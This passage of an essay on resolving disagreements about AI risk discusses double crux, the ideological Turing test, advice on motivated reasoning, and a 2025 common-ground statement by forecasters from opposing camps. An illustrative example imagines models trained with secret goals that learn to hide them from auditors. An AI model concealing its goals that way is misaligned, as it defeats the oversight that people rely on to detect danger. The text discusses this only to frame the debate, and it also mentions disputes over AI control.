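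The two people begin by making the disagreement concrete, preferably by turning it into a choice between actions. Each privately lists what would change their mind, so that neither copies the other. They then compare lists. When they find something that might change both their minds, each imagines it settled the other way and checks whether their opinion would change. Sabien thinks the method also needs good faith, curiosity, a willingness to be wrong, and confidence that the question has an answer.

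Suppose Nadia puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five and supports a law limiting the largest training runs. Ana is sure superintelligence is coming but puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand, and she opposes the law. Ana reads from her list first. "I think testers will catch a dangerous system before anyone gives it real power," she says. "If they can't, I'd want your law."

Nadia has written something similar, but she thinks "catch" is too vague. They agree on an experiment in which a company trains secret goals into ten models and outside auditors have a month to find them. Ana says she will support the law if the auditors miss five or more, and she asks whether Nadia will drop her support for it if they find nine.

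Nadia starts to say yes but stops because those models wouldn't be trying to fool anyone. She also notices that she was hoping to find an objection, because the group she wants to work for exists to pass this law. They change the experiment so that the models know about the audit and have learned to hide their goals. "All right," Nadia says. "If the auditors find nine of those, I'd settle for compulsory audits."

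Neither woman has changed her estimate, and if the auditors find six, seven or eight of the goals, the two women will have to talk again. But both now accept that a bad enough result would justify the law and a good enough one would make it unnecessary. In a later version of *Double Crux*, written for CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts agreement on such statements as success, whether or not the two people go on to agree about the conclusion.

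Sabien also admits in the handbook that the technique "has yet to receive formal study". The closest thing to a test on AI risk is the 2023 collaboration, whose participants spent two months looking for cruxes and found none that would be expected to close much of the gap. The method may suit smaller questions better. Dan, who worked at CFAR, expected it to be especially useful for disagreements such as what two start-up founders should focus on. Founders share an aim and soon see how their decision turns out.

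One reader of the handbook had watched people use double crux to debate something like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, though none of them knew any medicine. They searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have consulted a textbook. Double crux is also difficult when people trust different kinds of evidence. If one person wants a demonstration and the other thinks a sound argument is enough, they may trace their disagreement to that difference and be unable to get any further. This seems to have happened to Blake and Teshi, two of the forecasters of 2023.

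### Passing for the other side

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. A skeptic might write the case that superintelligence is dangerous as though he believed it, and judges would try to tell his version from a believer's. If they can't, he understands the view he rejects.

Liron Shapira tried something like this in his debate with Steven Balik about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for violence. According to the chapter headings, Shapira passed the test and the two men then found common ground. Seventy-five seconds later, they were discussing why Balik calls Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". The debate was on Shapira's own programme, so the headings aren't independent evidence that he passed. Even if he did, that would show only that he understood Balik.

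### Herd's advice

Herd's remedies are mostly for people to use on themselves. He recommends noticing when an argument is unpleasant to think about, and asking whether the discomfort comes from the argument or from the people who make it. He suggests trying to enjoy being wrong, because the wish for a pleasant feeling would then work against bias. He also recommends an exercise called leaving a line of retreat, in which a person works out how she would cope if a belief she dreads turned out to be true. Tom, the invented recruit to an AI company, could look into what other jobs he might get. He could then ask whether his employer is dangerous without feeling that his whole future depends on the answer.

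Herd recommends giving estimates as ranges in public discussion. Listeners learn more about a speaker's uncertainty from "10–30%" than from "maybe 20%", and they are less likely to drop the uncertainty when they repeat the estimate. He also wants people to say how much of their estimate comes from other people's opinions, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he gave two figures, so that listeners don't count the same opinion twice.

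Herd's last suggestion is to be nice. An irritated listener has a new motive to reject whatever the speaker says, so he calls good manners "load-bearing for rationality". Scott Alexander's plan to ask Steven Pinker "Really? Really?" after each sentence would go against this advice.

Herd calls all of this speculative and says he can't strongly claim that any of it is worth the time. He reports that he liked people more once he thought of them as biased and fallible rather than stupid or malicious, and that many of his own beliefs weakened or disappeared. Liking people more is a clear gain, but the loss of confidence is harder to judge because people can also be less confident than the evidence warrants. Herd warns that reading his essay might have that effect. A reader objected that people dismiss the possibility of justified confidence too quickly. Herd agreed that experts can sometimes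 be justifiably confident while others disagree, but thought they should be very suspicious when they seem to be in that position.

### Why it might not work

Learning about motivated reasoning also gives people a new way to insult each other. Even a sincere question about someone's deeper reasons can go badly. Sabien warns that a proposal to discuss the reasons behind a person's beliefs sounds like a trap if that person is already angry. If Tom tells Priya, the lawyer who left her firm to campaign against AI, that she should examine her attachment to the cause, she will probably reply that his salary biases him. This seems a good reason to ask mostly about one's own motives, unless the other person has agreed to discuss theirs.

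Knowing about a bias often does little to remove it. Herd, who studied biases for a living, doesn't think he has come close to correcting all of his own. He suggests that Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein may have worked together so well because they understood bias, then adds that he may believe this because he wants to. The successful training on retracted misinformation shows that knowledge can help, at least when people know which belief needs correcting. The 1984 experiments suggest that a specific instruction, such as to imagine the opposite result, helps more than a general resolution to be fair.

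The most serious objection is that people would still disagree honestly without motivated reasoning. Sabien cites a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which implies that perfectly rational people who know each other's opinions can't go on disagreeing if they started with the same prior beliefs. But the two groups of forecasters in 2023 started from different ideas of what normally happens. Someone with no wishes about AI would still have to choose between these starting points.

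### Agreeing without the same forecast

People can agree on a policy without agreeing on how large the risk is. Suppose that compulsory audits would cut the risk by a tenth, whatever its size. With eight billion people alive, the audits would save 160 million lives on average by Nadia's estimate and 800,000 by Ana's. If the audits cost little, both women should want them.

They would disagree again if the audits delayed superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence would end the 170,000 deaths that Nick Bostrom says occur every day. If they count only the lives of people alive today, Ana should accept a delay of less than five days for the safety the audits provide, and Nadia about two and a half years. We should therefore expect the two sides to agree about cheap precautions and to keep arguing about long pauses.

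A joint statement from November 2025 fits this pattern. In April of that year, *AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander and his co-authors, had forecast superintelligence, and *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had argued that AI would spread gradually. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a Center for Security and Emerging Technology workshop, looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a list of what they had in common, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

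They agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. They also agreed that if anyone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet none would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris in late 2029.

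Their forecasts remained far apart. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed had median dates for strong AGI of 2030 (Daniel Kokotajlo), 2033 (Thomas Larsen) and 2035 (Eli Lifland). Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another fifty years.

Kapoor and colleagues wanted companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test the most advanced systems, and the law to protect whistleblowers better. Their proposals did not include a pause. They thought nobody should give current AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that a secret, rapid increase in AI's abilities would be dangerous.

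Some of this agreement came easily, because it is safer to say that something might happen than that it will. The two sides still disagreed on an important point about safety. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that other ways of controlling AI would help even where alignment failed, whereas the *AI 2027* authors expected those controls to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by members of the *AI 2027* camp, disputes six of their opponents' claims, including that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Kapoor and Narayanan's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a middle ground is hard to find.

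Still, this is probably the best example of cooperation between the two sides, and it seems to owe little to the study of motives. The participants compared specific predictions, and someone wrote down the ones they shared. They may have come to like each other better, but the published statement discusses their reasons, not their motives. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) have since tried to build on shared aims in a similar way. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* aims to shift the polarized debate towards concrete plans for keeping people in control of their lives and preserving stability between competing powers.

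The signatories also said they were working together on measurements that would show which side's predicted future was arriving. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor introduced CRUX, a project for evaluating the most advanced AI, but the fifteen co-authors listed in Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) include nobody from the *AI 2027* team. The Asterisk statement already mentions one possible sign, AI learning to improve itself. A footnote quotes Kapoor and Narayanan's admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI learned to do so.
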